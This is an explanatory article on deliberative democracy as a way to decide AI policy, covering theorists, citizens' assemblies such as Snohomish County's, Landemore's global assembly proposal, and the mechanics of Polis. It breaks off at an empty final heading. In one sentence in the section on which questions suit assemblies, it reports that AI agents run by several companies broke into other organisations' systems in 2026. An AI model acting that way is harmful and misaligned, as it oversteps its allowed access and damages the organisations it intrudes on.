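# Deliberative democracy as a way to decide questions about AI

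## Why reasoned public discussion is said to make decisions legitimate

Deliberative democracy is the theory in political philosophy that a collective decision is legitimate only if it comes out of free, equal and reasoned discussion among the people it binds. A decision is legitimate if those people have a reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. In this kind of discussion, called deliberation, people give reasons, hear the reasons of others, and may change their minds before deciding.

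The idea is much older than mass democracy and was long in tension with it. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), by the American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, begins with Aristotle, who thought that ordinary citizens debating together could make better decisions than experts acting alone, but still preferred aristocracy. Edmund Burke defended Parliament as a deliberative assembly against appeals to popular opinion, and John Stuart Mill wanted the better educated to lead the discussion. In the twentieth century, writers such as John Dewey began to treat discussion among all citizens as a condition of democracy. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas then did more than anyone to revive the idea. He died in March 2026, aged 96, according to *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky 2026), a review of a book about his public life. By then, AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI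 had begun to borrow from this tradition when they asked the public how their models should behave.

Such companies must decide, for example, whether a chatbot should answer an adult who asks what dose of an illegal drug is dangerous. Some people say it should, because the adult will probably take the drug anyway and knowing the dangerous dose could save their life. Others say it should refuse, because an answer may look like permission and the chatbot cannot reliably distinguish a cautious user from a suicidal one. Better evidence would narrow this dispute but not end it, because people who agreed on the evidence could still disagree about how much risk an adult may choose to take.

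The company could commission a poll, which would give a definite number. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that polls usually cover only a few judgements, leave no room to discuss other people's views and can give different results depending on how the question is worded. The company could instead ask toxicologists and addiction doctors, who know what happens to people who misjudge a dose but aren't trained to weigh liberty against safety on everyone else's behalf. Or it could bring together ordinary people who disagree, let them question the doctors and one another, and then ask them for a decision.

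Tessler and colleagues recount that Americans took 20 years to settle a similar question, how to allocate donor kidneys, through public discussion. The rules took account of time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a transplant would bring. Critics objected that this might disadvantage older patients and overlook medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the issue over many rounds of public consultation, and the resulting algorithm weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it.

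### Three versions of the ideal

Habermas expressed the core of the theory in his discourse principle. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he held that a rule of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as participants in a rational discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists his rules for such a discussion. Anyone able to speak and act may join, question any claim, introduce any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. These rules are meant to exclude threats, money and rank, so that only the "unforced force of the better argument" sways people. Steiner (2012) stresses in *Force of better argument in deliberation* that the participants must also work out together what makes an argument better.

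Habermas (1998) argued that one wise and fair-minded person can't work out a rule by imagining what everybody would agree to, because people's lives and interests have grown too different. Each person has to test the rule from his or her own point of view, in actual communication with others. This counts against leaving a chatbot's rules to a few thoughtful employees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the objection that no real discussion can include everyone a rule affects, so some participants must speak for absent people, which makes discussing less different from imagining.

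Habermas added a narrower "principle of democracy" for law, which holds that statutes are legitimate only if all citizens could agree to them in a lawmaking discussion that the law itself has set up. He allowed for fair compromises as well as moral agreement. In his account, public opinion forms in a loose network of conversations outside the state, then passes into parliament, which turns it into law. William Scheuerman has objected that Habermas never specified where in actual institutions this transfer happens or how it works. A company that invites public discussion but keeps the decision for itself also leaves unspecified where and how the discussion affects the decision.

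The American philosopher Joshua Cohen was more concrete. Peter, in *Deliberative democracy*, quotes his picture of an association that justifies its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". In the essay *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Cohen described an ideal procedure that real institutions should try to mirror, and gave it four conditions:

- It is free. Participants treat no prior authority as binding, only the results of the deliberation and the conditions that make it possible, and they expect to be able to act on those results.
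- It is reasoned. People state their reasons for proposing, supporting or criticising something, and a proposal stands or falls on those reasons.
- Its participants are equal, both formally and in substance. Everyone may propose, criticise and vote, and existing differences in wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute.
- It aims at consensus, on reasons that persuade everyone. If they find no such reasons, they vote, under some form of majority rule.

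On Cohen's account, a decision is legitimate if and only if free and equal people, reasoning together, could have agreed to it. These conditions are demanding. For example, a company that convenes a panel on drug questions but keeps a veto breaches the condition of freedom, however good the discussion was.

Gutmann and Thompson start from the fact that moral disagreement persists. Their central requirement is reciprocity, which means that people who want to impose a rule on others owe them reasons that no one looking for fair terms of cooperation could reasonably reject. Publicity requires open discussion and reasons that the people addressed can understand. Technical evidence can meet this requirement, unlike appeals to divine revelation, provided the experts explain the basis of their conclusions and citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or other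 experts with a motive to catch their mistakes. Gutmann and Thompson even allow secret evidence, if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. Much of what AI companies know about their own models is secret. Accountability requires decision-makers to answer to everyone their decisions bind, including people who never chose them.

They also insist that every decision is provisional, meaning that it binds for a time but citizens may reopen it. Human understanding is imperfect, so a decision that seems sound today may look wrong next year. People who lost the argument will also put up with the result more readily if they have a chance to reverse it.

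The three accounts differ most over how much agreement to aim for. Habermas and Cohen keep reasoned consensus as the ideal, though neither expects it often. Gutmann and Thompson think reasonable views sometimes conflict and that a democracy should learn to accept this. The accounts also differ over rights. Cohen objected that equal liberties do not follow from Habermas's discourse principle, while Gutmann and Thompson include substantive principles such as non-discrimination in the theory itself and leave those open to revision too. On the drug question, Habermas would ask whether everyone affected could agree to the chatbot's rule. Gutmann and Thompson would settle for a rule that its opponents can respect and can contest again when the next model comes out.

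### Discussion against counting

The main rival to deliberation is aggregation, which combines people's existing preferences by voting or polling, without requiring anyone to justify them. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that aggregation has advantages, since it yields a definite result by a procedure few people dispute, without judging what anyone wants. They object that it takes existing preferences, and the distribution of power that helped to form them, as a fixed starting point, and that it gives citizens no way to challenge the method of counting.

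Advocates' best example is Oregon in the early 1990s, where a state commission had to decide which treatments Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, would cover. The commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit. It put capping a tooth far above removing an appendix, which caused a public outcry. A referendum would not have helped much, because public opinion on such a complex matter was unformed and would have depended on how officials phrased the questions. So the commission sponsored community meetings, revised the list in response, and sent it to the legislature. Once legislators saw which treatments the budget would cut, they found more money. Deliberation changed what the legislators voted on, but they still settled the remaining disagreement by majority vote, and the poor people who stood to lose treatment had been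 absent from the process.

### Legitimate and correct are different things

Defenders of deliberation often fail to separate the claim that it makes decisions legitimate from the claim that it makes them more accurate. A closed committee of toxicologists might deliberate well and reach the right answer about doses without giving anyone else a reason to obey it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont warns that being deliberative and being democratic are different properties, and that nothing guarantees in advance that they go together. Gutmann and Thompson argue that officials owe reasons to the people they bind, whatever the outcome, but also that a process that generally produced bad decisions would hardly express respect for anyone.

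The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes the best-known case that deliberation leads to more accurate decisions in *Democratic Reason* (2012). She starts from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem and try to solve it. Experts with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point, whereas in a mixed group somebody else can carry on from there. One of her illustrations is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which only a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people hold a switchblade. Since nobody can tell beforehand whose perspective a problem will need, she concludes that including many people is the safest way to get it. Jonathan Benson (2021) has argued that diversity brings diminishing returns as problems grow in scope and complexity, a criticism that Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) cite in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic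 agents*. Landemore's argument also works only where people can recognise a better solution when they see one, which is plausible for deciding which warning leads users to take less, but much less so for deciding how far a company may protect adults from themselves.

The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, is an older argument for the wisdom of majorities that does not depend on discussion. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, each of n voters (n odd) finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

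Discussion affects both p and independence. People who hear new evidence and good objections may each become more accurate, but they also start to make the same mistakes because they have heard the same speakers. Suppose a debate raises every voter's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but only because the 101 voters have split into five camps of about equal size, each copying one persuasive speaker who is right 70% of the time. The vote now amounts to five independent judgements, and the majority is right about 84% of the time, which is less often than before the debate even though every voter has improved. This is an extreme case, and if the voters had reached 70% while still thinking separately, the majority would almost never be wrong. But people are poor at noticing when their judgements have stopped being independent. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez,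 Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes "correlation neglect", the habit of treating sources that share an origin as separate confirmation, which leaves people overconfident.

A worse danger with a new technology is that most people may share a false belief about it. If most people believe, for example, that a chatbot looks up its answers in a store of checked facts, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right on any question that depends on this belief. Adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Discussion among people who all share the error will not correct it unless someone brings in the missing information and the group has some reason to believe that information.

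### Who sounds reasonable

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that the demand for calm, general, well-ordered argument favours people who already have power. She pointed to research on American juries, in which men and people with high-status jobs talked more and more often became foreperson. She thought some people go unheard however good their reasons are. She proposed making greater use of testimony, in which people tell their own story without having to present it as a claim about the common good. Iris Marion Young similarly argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that people can be included in a discussion and still find that nobody takes their way of speaking seriously. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as political communication alongside argument.

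Cohen's condition of equality rules all this out only in theory. He later acknowledged, in a passage that a reader quotes under the blog post *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), that in his model and Habermas's "inequalities in power are stipulated away". Deliberative democrats have since made substantial concessions. Hejny and Andersen (2016) describe how Jane Mansbridge and colleagues moved from the classic ideal of consensus towards one that admits openly stated self-interest. Others address the problem through the design of discussions. The organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls use trained moderators partly to stop confident speakers from taking over. Gutmann and Thompson add that the alternative is no better for the weak, because even in poor conditions people take a broader view when they exchange moral reasons than when only power counts.

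An experiment with AI agents suggests that influence can remain unequal even when social rank is hidden. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 text discussions in which agents, each speaking for a simulated person, divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. The agents used aliases, so nobody could see anyone's sex, accent or job. Agents instructed to write longer messages, or to cooperate less, moved the final budget closer to what their person wanted. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference, so the result does not support the worry that discussion favors people who argue in a logical style. The experiment is also limited because AI agents are a weak guide to how people treat one another.

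The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe's objection is more fundamental, because better moderation would not answer it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argued that conflict between groups is a permanent part of politics, and that any consensus reflects who has the most power at the time and leaves some people out. Presenting that consensus as the result of reasoning hides their exclusion, and their anger may return in uglier forms. She wanted opponents to fight openly as adversaries who accept each other's right to exist.

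Gutmann and Thompson can accept much of this. They expect disagreement to last, warn that pursuing a single comprehensive good may become tyrannical, and keep every decision open to challenge. But they do not fully answer Mouffe's question of who decides which disagreements count as reasonable, or what goes on the agenda. In Oregon, the real injustice was that the state rationed care only for the poor, and the remedy, a larger budget, was not on the agreed agenda of the community meetings. A company that asks the public what its chatbot should refuse has likewise assumed that it should be the one asking.

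### A checklist for real procedures

No procedure does well on everything. James Fishkin, the political scientist behind deliberative polling, describes a three-way tension between political equality, mass participation and real deliberation. As Tessler and colleagues explain it, large-scale voting gives up deliberation, online forums tend to give up equality, and carefully structured discussions are hard to extend to large numbers. With that in mind, the theory and its critics suggest five things to ask of any attempt to consult the public about AI:

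- Inclusion: do the people the decision affects take part, or at least people likely to speak for them? Enríquez and colleagues note that town halls tend to lose working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers.
- Equality: once people are there, does their influence depend on confidence, status or the sheer length of what they say?
- Reasons exchanged: do participants answer one another and have a real chance to change their minds, or does someone just collect their opinions?
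- Information: do they hear evidence they can understand, from sources they have grounds to trust, including evidence against what most of them believe?
- Effect on the decision: does whoever holds the power act on the result or explain publicly why not, and can people reopen the question later?

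## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, in general and on AI

Two procedures are designed to meet all five demands, and both select participants by lottery. In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to a couple of hundred ordinary people study a public question over several days or weekends, then vote on recommendations they have written. In a deliberative poll, which Fishkin devised in 1988, a larger random sample answers the same survey before and after a few days of informed discussion. Political scientists call both groups mini-publics, because organisers choose the members to mirror a population.

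### From the invitation to the vote

Choosing people by lottery is called sortition, and it usually takes two lotteries. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised the British Parliament in 2020, wrote to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and 1,748 people volunteered, about one for every 17 letters. A computer then drew 110 of them at random, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

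Quotas make the second lottery unequal. If few young men without degrees volunteer, each of them is almost sure of a seat, while retired graduates compete for theirs. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021), Flanigan and colleagues showed how to limit this inequality. Their program looks for panels that satisfy every quota and gives each a probability of being chosen. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the total probability of the panels that include them. The program sets these probabilities to make the smallest chance any volunteer has as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

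Most people don't reply to the invitation, and no algorithm can select those who don't. Suppose half of a population trusts the government, and 6% of that half accept an invitation but only 2% of the other half do. Three quarters of the volunteers will then trust the government, and matching them to the census by age and sex will barely change that. Organisers can correct for an attitude if they ask about it, as Climate Assembly UK did with a quota for how worried people were about climate change. But they can't do this for every attitude that affects whether people reply.

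Before the members meet, people with opposing views check the briefing material for balance. Members then talk in small groups, with moderators who keep their opinions to themselves and draw out the quieter people. Each group prepares questions for experts who disagree with one another.

A deliberative poll ends with each participant privately answering the original questionnaire again, and nobody asks the group to agree. The result is an estimate of what the population would think if everyone had the same time and information, but only on questions the organisers wrote beforehand. Members of a citizens' assembly instead draft proposals, criticise one another's drafts and vote, and a proposal often needs well over half the votes to pass. They can propose ideas the organisers hadn't thought of, but they have to negotiate the wording with people who may be more confident than they are.

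### Whether discussion moderates opinions or hardens them

The best controlled evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas. It ran for four days in September 2019, according to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?* The voters discussed the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of such events, the organisers used stratified sampling for both groups.

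Opinions changed considerably. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 83% to 59%. Supporters of each party also warmed towards the other by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues contrast these results with research that would have predicted the opposite. The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused the change, but it can't show which part of the weekend did, because the event combined briefings, experts, moderators and the company of strangers.

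The new opinions seem to have faded. A question for students on PolicyEd, a Hoover Institution teaching site, is why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Yet when the organisers surveyed both groups again about a year later, they found significant differences in voting intentions and in actual voting. A long-lasting rule based on such an event may therefore rest on a considered opinion that most people never held and that the participants did not keep.

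In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave reasons to expect polarization, drawing on decades of experiments in which people who talked together ended up further in the direction they already leaned. If most people in a room mildly distrust AI, they will hear more arguments against it than for it, and those who want the others' approval will move towards what seems to be the majority view. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado. Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups mostly more conservative. The shift appeared even in what people wrote privately after the discussion, so a secret questionnaire is not enough to prevent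 it.

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 deliberative polls. They also tested for domination, in which a group's average opinion moves towards the initial views of its socially advantaged members. Neither effect was strong or routine. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle and slightly away from the views of the advantaged. The results are reassuring evidence about Fishkin's method, though he helped to produce them, but they are weak evidence about discussions run in other ways.

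Sunstein's groups were like-minded, whereas deliberative polls mix people at random. But a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015) suggests that the way a discussion is run also matters. They grouped people with similar views on immigration and gave them balanced information, a moderator and rules for the discussion. The groups did not polarize, and people hostile to immigration became more tolerant. If information and moderation can do this even among people who agree, whoever writes the briefing has a lot of power over the result.

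### Twenty-nine people in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In 2025 reporters used public records to show that officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* recounts that a Republican and a Democrat on the county council then backed an assembly on how the county should use AI. Civic Genius, a nonprofit, mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services to reach people without a permanent address. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, Civic Genius then used software to draw a representative sample at random.

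Civic Genius selected 40 people, which New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives as the number of participants. According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 people showed up on the first day and 29 helped settle the final recommendations. Civic Genius provided childcare and paid each participant $500 for about 40 hours, which is less than the state's minimum wage.

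The Snohomish County participants met over three weekends in May and June 2026. They spent the first weekend questioning experts and studying a list of AI tools the county already had, including licence-plate cameras and a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. One participant asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a heart-attack victim pleading with an automated operator that was slow to understand, and began drafting proposals. They voted anonymously on the third weekend, and 35 of more than 50 proposals received the 80% needed to pass.

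Some participants joined because they had strong views about AI. One woman was "very against AI", and a software engineer hoped to help the county use more of it. The engineer and another participant, who had wanted to stop everything, told reporters that the discussions had broadened their thinking. These accounts are anecdotal, since no control group answered the same questions.

With 29 people voting, a proposal needed 24 votes to reach the 80% threshold. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 23 votes (79%) and failed by one. If the 29 were a true random sample, a proposal that 90% of residents would back after the same three weekends would pass about 94% of the time, one with exactly 80% support slightly less than half the time, and one with 70% support about 9% of the time. The threshold is therefore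 good at separating popular proposals from divisive ones, but we can infer almost nothing about the county's views from the jobs proposal's narrow failure. The members could also see the running count as they voted, which gave undecided members a reason to follow the majority.

The one proposal that won every vote was that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution once the scale of the problem, accuracy and accountability have been weighed. Hardly anyone could object to that, because it leaves open who decides what is best. In more specific proposals, members wanted the county to tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms someone, and set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and staff.

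The organisers controlled the agenda more tightly than some members liked. When people raised the environmental impact of data centres, facilitators steered them back to what the county controls directly. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators put them in an appendix. The speakers included AI company leaders but no county staff. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for people they could not question. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America as an adviser on the design. FIDE was also to evaluate the process, so it would be partly judging its own advice.

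The council had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Members presented their report on 8 July, and Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported the council's recognition of it days later. Jared Mead, one of the two sponsors, doubted that the council could adopt everything but told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that shelving the proposals would be disappointing. By early December there was no public sign that the council had made any of them law.

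### Meta's forums and the lack of national assemblies

Meta has consulted far more people. In 2022, it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to run an online deliberative poll on bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It then held Community Forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that each had more than 1,000 participants. The 2023 forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After discussion, majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to draw on past conversations and to behave in a human-like way, as long as users knew about it.

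These answers are useful because they name the safeguard that makes a practice acceptable. But Meta chose the questions and did not commit to following the answers, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its chatbots to them. Landemore praises the method but calls for a standing institution instead of "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

National governments have done less. The closest to a national assembly on AI was probably a Belgian panel of 60 people, chosen by lottery, who met over three weekends in early 2024 to give their views on the European Union's AI policy. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression were only partly about AI. They recommended transparency in algorithmic decisions, a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

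### Should anyone have to obey an assembly?

A government can promise to act on a citizens' assembly's proposals and then reject or weaken many of them. After the yellow-vest protests, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened 150 people chosen by lottery and asked them how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulation. They delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost immediately, including a tax on dividends, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. In February 2021 the members met again to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

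In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues against making the results binding. Members of a mini-public resemble everyone else when they arrive, but the learning and discussion that make their opinions worth having also make those opinions different from everyone else's. A citizen who stayed at home never heard the arguments, did not choose the members and can't vote them out. Expecting that person to accept the result because a well-informed sample reached it is asking for blind deference. Lafont would use mini-publics to inform and challenge public debate, so that other citizens can decide whether they are persuaded.

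Landemore replies in *Open Democracy* (2020) that citizens already let elected politicians decide questions the citizens themselves have not studied. Representation by lottery at least gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, and citizens need not defer blindly if the proceedings are public and voters can have the last word. In Ireland, for example, a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum to remove the constitutional ban.

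This is a good answer to Lafont's objection where a referendum follows. The objection also has little force against Snohomish County, where elected councillors decide. The objection is much harder to answer for a company that adopted a panel's rules for a chatbot used in 150 countries, or for a global assembly, because no electorate could confirm or overturn the result.

### Plans for a global assembly

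In August 2026 Landemore nonetheless proposed a worldwide process in three tiers. In the first, AI companies would use their chatbots, several of which reach around a billion people a month, to ask users what AI should do and never do. Within months, models would condense the answers into an interim draft and show where regions disagree. In the second, people would discuss and correct that draft together online, with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

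Starting with the companies is meant to save time. Snohomish County took about a year to go from a council resolution to a report by 29 people, and Landemore thinks AI may be moving too fast for a global version that takes several years. But the companies would then control the questions, the list of people asked and the models that summarise the answers. Landemore accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not end up controlling the whole process.

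Other campaigners would begin with local meetings. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to feed into international AI governance. In one of several designs in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), partners would hold local dialogues using a common framework and pool the findings. With this approach the companies would not chair the meetings, but the process would be slower than Landemore wants.

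The global text would not legally bind anyone. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which gained influence over decades. That slow pace is hard to reconcile with the argument for hurrying. Landemore adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But the governments and companies that control the research and chips would have to impose this penalty, and some of them are the most likely to refuse to take part.

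A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), which Landemore wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, made a more specific proposal about slowing AI development down. It compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt. The hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

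Suppose a shared slowdown is worth S to each side, racing is worth H whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A side that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q does better to slow down if q × S is greater than H. If S is 3 and H is 2, it has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness whom all sides believe, both of which would raise q. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee, but the labs engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and governments.

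The argument depends on both sides preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If one side would rather race while its rival holds back, knowing that the rival will hold back only makes racing more attractive, and no witness can help. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and changing the outcome takes enforcement. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" when explaining why the United States should keep its lead over China. In the five 2026 polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The administration rejected a slowdown anyway, so it may not listen to an assembly. The Chinese government would also have to believe that the members were independent, and Chinese members would have to feel free to disagree with it.

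### Which AI questions suit an assembly

Assemblies are best at setting values, such as how much risk to accept and for what benefit. In Snohomish County, one group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found was wrong more than 15% of the time, and others wanted a limit nearer 5%. Ordinary people are well placed to say how many mistakes they would tolerate in a system that helps 911 operators, but they need engineers to tell them how often the system makes mistakes and how often operators make them without it.

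Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Finding out how they did it requires specialists who have access to the logs and can start immediately, and an assembly that meets over three weekends would be too slow. Sharing the details with a large group could also help future attackers.

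In an emergency, officials have to act before anyone can convene an assembly, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance. For instance, it could decide whether a regulator may switch off a model that hospitals rely on, for how long, and who has to approve an extension.

Afterwards, an assembly could review what officials and companies did, much as a jury does, by questioning experts and judging conduct against existing rules. It would need the power to demand documents. The witness that Landemore and Tang want would do this kind of work. Its members could not detect a secret training run, but they could judge whether a lab had kept its word if they chose the evaluators themselves.

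## Polis and AI systems that collect and combine opinions

Citizens' assemblies are slow, include few people, and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Fulay, Ravi and colleagues note in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026). A government can instead invite everyone to comment online, but most people then state their own view without engaging with anyone else's, and officials have to sort through large numbers of near-duplicate comments.

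Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012, is the best-known system for collecting and combining the opinions of large groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected data from 271 Polis conversations, the largest of which drew more than 33,000 supporters of a German left-wing movement. Anthropic has used Polis to draft principles for a language model. Newer systems use AI more extensively, for example to write a group's common position or to argue on behalf of someone who is absent.

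### How Polis sorts people into groups

An organiser poses a broad question and writes some opening statements, typically about 23 in the 119 conversations that Gelauff analysed in detail. Each participant sees one statement at a time and can choose agree, disagree or pass, but cannot reply to it. Anyone can add a statement of up to 140 characters, though in about half of the conversations a moderator had to approve it first.

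The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *Polis* (2021), by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who include the software's developers, describes how the software processes this table. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements.

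With 100 statements, each person's row is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal components analysis finds the direction through that space along which the voters differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining difference. Each voter's position along these two directions gives a point on a flat map. The filled-in averages pull people who voted on few statements towards the middle, so the software multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/c), where C is the number of statements and c is the number the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far from the centre.

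K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. The software places k centres, assigns each voter to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its voters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries every k from two to five and keeps the one that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. Because it never tries a single group, it will divide even a fairly united public.

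In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to every stage of this process. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal components analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their own views. The filled-in votes are probably the most serious problem. In the more open-ended conversations that Gelauff studied, the typical participant voted on only about 15% of the available statements, so most of that person's answers were averages.

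The software also selects which statement each person sees next. It favours statements that are new, that help to place people on the map, or that others have agreed with. Gelauff calculates that a statement whose first ten voters all accepted it is 121 times as likely to be shown as an equally divisive one whose first ten voters all rejected it. This saves participants' time, but the first ten people to see an unpopular idea can make others much less likely to see it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement roughly the same chance of being shown.

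### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by how well they do in every group, using a score called group-aware consensus. For a statement s,

GAC(s) = the product, over all groups g, of P(agree | g, s)

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated share of group g's votes on s that are agreements. (The software adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, so that a group that hasn't voted counts as one half. With large groups this hardly matters, and the figures below leave it out.)

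Suppose 1,000 people vote on rules for a chatbot, and Polis sorts them into a group of 900 and a group of 100. One statement is that the chatbot should refuse every question about drug doses. 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree, so overall support is 87.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. Another statement is that the chatbot should answer but add a helpline number. 75% of each group agree, so overall support is only 75%, but the score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, and Polis ranks this statement far above the first.

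Whether that order is right depends on who the 100 are. If they are the people who take the drugs, there is a good case for giving them something close to a veto. If they merely share an unusual opinion, a tenth of the participants are blocking what nearly everyone else wants. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents this power of a small, united group as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. But the formula doesn't account for a group's size or its members' stake in the question. A campaign might be able to create such a group by getting enough supporters to vote alike.

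The score also falls as the number of groups rises. If 80% of every group agree with a statement, it scores 0.8² = 0.64 with two groups but 0.8⁵ = 0.33 with five, although support is the same. Scores from different clusterings therefore can't be compared. Taking the square root with two groups and the fifth root with five would give 0.8 both times, but the result would still depend on how the software grouped people.

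That grouping is less stable than it looks on the map. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the outcome depends partly on the order of events. Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the published votes. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a higher one. He does not argue that his numbers are more correct. But when an organiser announces that the public falls into two camps, that division may be an artefact of the software.

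Grossi describes an alternative that doesn't require dividing participants into groups. An algorithm picks a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, so on a list of ten, any tenth of the participants who agree on something get at least one statement. Unlike group-aware consensus, which shows what no group objects to much, such a list would show what minorities want. Gelauff cites a randomised trial from 2024 in which people felt better represented by a summary from one of these methods than by the one from Polis.

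### Uber in Taiwan

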